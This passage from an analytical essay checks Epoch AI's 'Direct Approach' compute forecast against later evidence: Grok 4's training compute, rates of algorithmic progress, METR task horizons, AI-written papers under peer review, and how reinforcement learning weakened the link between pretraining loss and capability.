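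The table compares these estimates with the central run from the last section.

| | Central assumption | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run, 2025 | $530 million | $490 million |
| FLOP per dollar, 2025 | 9 × 10^17 | 1 × 10^18 |
| Compute of the largest run, 2025 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Growth in training compute, per year | 4.4-fold | about 5-fold |
| Gain from better algorithms, per year | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold |

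The close match on cost and compute is partly luck, because the figures for Grok 4 rest on public statements by xAI, which Epoch AI describes as often vague. But the other spending forecasts were much further off. The midpoint of the launch inputs from May 2023 implies about $160 million for the largest run of 2025. The tournament experts' inputs imply about $76 million, and the superforecasters' imply about $41 million, a twelfth of what Grok 4 cost. Epoch raised its assumed growth rate of spending in October 2023, which brought its forecast closer to the Grok 4 estimate.

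Algorithms probably improved faster than the interactive model assumed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, while the interactive model's central inputs imply about every 14 months. The 8-month estimate comes from fitting test results of language models from 2012 to 2023 to a version of the Chinchilla law in which each year of progress has the same effect as more parameters and more text.

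The slower rate is still possible, since the 90 per cent interval for the halving time runs from 2 to 22 months. Ho and colleagues left the irreducible loss out of most of their fits because they could not estimate it well from their data. Leaving it out hardly changed the halving time, but the Direct Approach depends on how far a model's loss is above the irreducible loss. Their result is therefore only a rough guide to how much algorithmic progress helps a model pass for human.

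Together, the later estimates imply that effective compute grows about fourteenfold a year, compared with about eightfold under the model's central inputs. Astral Codex Ten reports that John Crox checked Davidson's model against Epoch's data in 2025 and found that two earlier forecasters, Cotra and Davidson, had also underestimated this growth.

Nobody seems to have published a training-compute estimate for the strongest closed models of 2026. Estimates for 2025 models are already uncertain. Epoch AI gives 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 but marks the number as speculative. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the total computing capacity that five developers use, but not how much went into any one model. Some 2026 models have probably used more training compute than Grok 4. Grok 3, from February 2025, is the first model in Epoch AI's data above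 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI's trend implies about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

Grok 4 is also evidence against low compute requirements. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8 months, algorithms improved about 32-fold in the 40 months between Chinchilla and Grok 4, which makes Grok 4's effective compute about 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP. World output has not jumped since. If Epoch's update on past training runs included one year at that level without transformative AI, the probability of a 10^27 FLOP requirement would fall to about 7 per cent of its original value instead of 68, and the probability of a 10^30 FLOP requirement would fall to about 71 per cent instead of 95.

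### The detection formula at Grok 4's scale

At 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the Chinchilla law gives a reducible loss of 0.085 nats per token with the published constants and 0.047 with the replication's. The ideal observer then needs 21 or 37 tokens, respectively, to identify the model's text. With the polled slowdown factor of 53, a human judge needs 53 times as many, or about 1,100 and 2,000 tokens.

These figures assume 2022 algorithms. The next table adds 40 months of algorithmic progress at the central rate that Ho and colleagues estimate and at both ends of their interval.

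| Algorithmic progress since 2022 | Tokens a judge needs, published constants | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,100 | 2,000 |
| Compute halves every 22 months | 1,300 | 2,500 |
| Every 8 months | 1,900 | 3,700 |
| Every 2 months | 9,200 | 24,000 |

Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fastest rate. At the central rate, text from a model of Grok 4's size would pass for human for between a third and two thirds of the length of an average scientific paper. If compute and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, and developers had enough text, the largest model's text would pass for human for the length of a whole paper around the middle of 2026 with the replication's constants, and early in 2028 with the published ones.

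Nobody appears to have tested this, and the formula applies only to plain language models. xAI's launch presentation suggested that a large part of Grok 4's compute, perhaps half, went into reinforcement learning, which the Chinchilla law doesn't cover. This makes little difference to the calculation, since halving the compute lowers the number of tokens by only about a tenth.

### Competence before imitation

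The best systems of 2026 can complete tasks that involve far more than 2,000 tokens of work. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the difficulty of software tasks by how long they take a skilled person. In May 2026, it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The model succeeded about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, and METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer. A person who thought in words at the speed of speech for 16 hours would get through about 190,000 tokens. That is roughly a hundred times what the formula gives for a model of Grok 4's size with the replication's constants.

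Progress in mathematics has been just as fast. Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a collection of problems whose hardest group, Tier 4, is at research level. In September 2026, the technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI system had solved, and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warns that results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

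None of this contradicts the Direct Approach. Barnett and Besiroglu claimed that passing for human is enough for competence, not that competence has to wait for it. With a slowdown factor of 53, passing for human over one paper takes about 2 × 10^31 FLOP with the published constants and 2 × 10^29 with the replication's. If models with around 10^28 FLOP of effective compute can already do some work of that length, the bound was one to three orders of magnitude too high for that work, about as loose as Epoch had expected. (The gap may be smaller, because the compute behind the 2026 results is unknown.)

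However, the bound is of little use for predicting when AI will be able to do a task, because early success can't contradict it. Only a model that passed for an expert over a whole task and still couldn't do the task would count against it. A forecaster who fully accepted the bound in 2023 would have had no reason to expect AI to do research mathematics in 2026 rather than 2032. The interactive model's early dates came from its projections of spending and from the 5/7 adjustment, not from the bound.

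The Lean proofs also make the human judge unnecessary. If a computer has verified a proof, and the theorem is the one mathematicians wanted, it doesn't matter whether the manuscript reads like a person's work. The Direct Approach needed human judges because most intellectual work has no such checker, and most science still doesn't.

### AI-written papers under review

The Tokyo company Sakana AI built the AI Scientist, a system that chooses a question in machine learning, runs experiments and writes a paper about them. In 2025, the company submitted three papers by the second version, *The AI Scientist-v2*, to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The organisers had agreed to the experiment, and the reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI system but not which ones. One paper received an average score of 6.33, high enough for acceptance, and the company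 withdrew it as planned.

This is much weaker evidence than it sounds. The team picked the three papers from a larger batch and judged that none met the standard of the main conference. It estimated acceptance rates at 60 to 70 per cent for workshops and 20 to 30 per cent for the main conference. The result is consistent with each paper having a 65 per cent chance of acceptance, like an ordinary human workshop submission, or only a 20 per cent chance. At 65 per cent, one acceptance or none would happen about 28 per cent of the time. At 20 per cent, at least one acceptance would happen about half the time.

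The reviewers also had to decide only whether a paper was good enough, while the judge in the Direct Approach has to work out who wrote the text. A reviewer might accept a paper even if she was sure a model had written it.

Kirgis and colleagues used better-informed judges in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research projects for NeurIPS, another leading conference, and had the projects' authors assess the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both of the agents' papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

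An older system passed once with ordinary reviewers, but a newer one later failed with expert judges. The choice of judge may matter more than the difference between the models. Someone who has worked on a question for months knows which explanations a good paper has to rule out, while a workshop reviewer may never have thought about them. But two case studies and three workshop papers are a very small sample, and the tasks were different.

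A paper can pass without sound science behind it. A sentence reporting that a method raised accuracy from 81 to 84 per cent looks the same whether the result came from a careful experiment, came from a bug or was made up. Barnett and Besiroglu allow their judge to use any tools, so she could ask for the code and records and rerun the experiment. If the code and records were nine times as long as the paper, and the model had to pass for human across all three, the horizon would be ten times as long and the compute requirement 400,000 to three million times larger.

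Another difficulty with using the scientific paper as a single yardstick is that one horizon length for "science" can't represent a system that is far ahead on one part of the work and behind on another. AI agents can now write and run the code, which may account for most of the hours in a machine-learning project. Deciding which experiment would settle the question takes up little of a paper's text and seems to be harder for them.

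### How ability came apart from the loss

Reinforcement learning is probably the main reason that models became competent before their text became hard to tell from human text. The Chinchilla law covers only pretraining, the text-prediction stage. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The model isn't rewarded for solving a problem the way a person would, so its loss on human text can stay the same or rise while it solves more problems.

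Training can greatly raise a model's success rate while changing its probabilities only slightly. Suppose a model succeeds in 2 per cent of its attempts at some kind of problem, and each attempt is 1,000 tokens long. If training removes all the failures and leaves the successful attempts in the same proportions as before, the success rate rises to 100 per cent. The KL divergence from the new model to the old one is ln(1/0.02), or 3.9 nats per attempt, which is only 0.004 nats per token. In pretraining at Grok 4's scale, about a third more compute would lower the loss by the same amount, according to the published constants. Real reinforcement learning is never this precise, but the example shows why a scaling law for the average loss can miss a large gain in ability.

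Reasoning at run time can improve results without any change to the model. If the same model makes 100 attempts and a program picks out a correct one, it succeeds 87 per cent of the time. Developers also train models to write long stretches of working before they answer, in which they can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Epoch AI estimates, with low precision, that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 3.4 × 10^25. According to the formula, their text would be about equally hard to tell from human text, but only Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained to reason at length before answering.

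*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025), which describes Epoch's economic model, assumes that 100 times more compute at run time can replace 10 times more compute in training. Starting from a model that uses as little compute as possible to run, it allows up to 100,000 times more compute at run time. This is equivalent to about two and a half orders of magnitude more training compute, or almost three years of progress in the interactive model before spending nears its limit. All of these numbers are rough, and the paper's range for the maximum increase in run-time compute is 1,000 to 10 million times.

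The link between pretraining compute and ability still holds in some areas. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied about 7,000 versions of language models from 2022 to 2026. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the score that only the top 2 per cent of models, including those given further training, exceed at a given level of pretraining compute. They then checked whether estimates from older open models held for newer ones.

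On four of the benchmarks, including tests of knowledge and multi-step reasoning, the line relating pretraining compute to attainable scores held over time, with errors of at most about two percentage points in the share of models below it. But on hard competition mathematics the line kept rising, so models could reach higher scores with the same pretraining compute. This may be because programs can check many mathematics answers, which makes the subject well suited to reinforcement learning.

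Zhang and colleagues also compared these scores with those of plain language models. The plain models were close to the line on a broad knowledge test but far below it in mathematics and in following instructions, where some scored worse than models trained with less compute. A plain model's loss may therefore be a fair guide to what it has learned from its training text, but a poor guide to how well a developer can teach it to reason. This matters for the Direct Approach because Barnett wanted to forecast reliable reasoning.

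### What Epoch used instead

Barnett and Besiroglu were core contributors to GATE, which requires an estimate of how much compute AI would need to automate every task in the economy. *GATE* takes its central value, 10^36.5 FLOP, from Cotra's Bio Anchors, whose compute estimate the Direct Approach had replaced. Its range of 10^33 to 10^41 also comes from Cotra's distribution. The paper includes a short history of compute-based forecasting, from the first comparisons with the brain to the Chinchilla law, but the Direct Approach does not appear in that history or in the references.

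The paper doesn't explain this choice. Part of the reason may be that automating every task is harder than writing convincing scientific papers. The Direct Approach's median of about 10^35 FLOP is within GATE's range, but the 5/7 adjustment lowers it to 10^32, which is below that range.

GATE also replaces the single threshold with a gradual schedule. AI can automate 10 per cent of tasks at the start, the share begins to rise at about 10^30.5 FLOP, and each further order of magnitude adds about 15 percentage points. On this schedule, Grok 4's training run was almost four orders of magnitude too small to automate any tasks beyond the initial 10 per cent. Even with the default maximum for run-time reasoning, it would be more than one order short. That looks too pessimistic for software, given METR's results. Epoch AI warns that GATE's outputs depend on its assumptions and are not Epoch's own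 forecasts, and that its numbers are less reliable than its general patterns.

Neither Barnett nor Besiroglu seems to have published a later verdict on the Direct Approach. Epoch AI logged no changes to the interactive model after March 2024. In a 2025 Epoch podcast, Barnett expected advanced AI to push annual US economic growth above 5 per cent between 2035 and 2040. His colleague Ege Erdil expected this around 2055 to 2060, because he saw slow progress in common sense, independent action and routine physical work. That year all three left Epoch and founded Mechanize, which builds simulated work environments for training AI by reinforcement learning.
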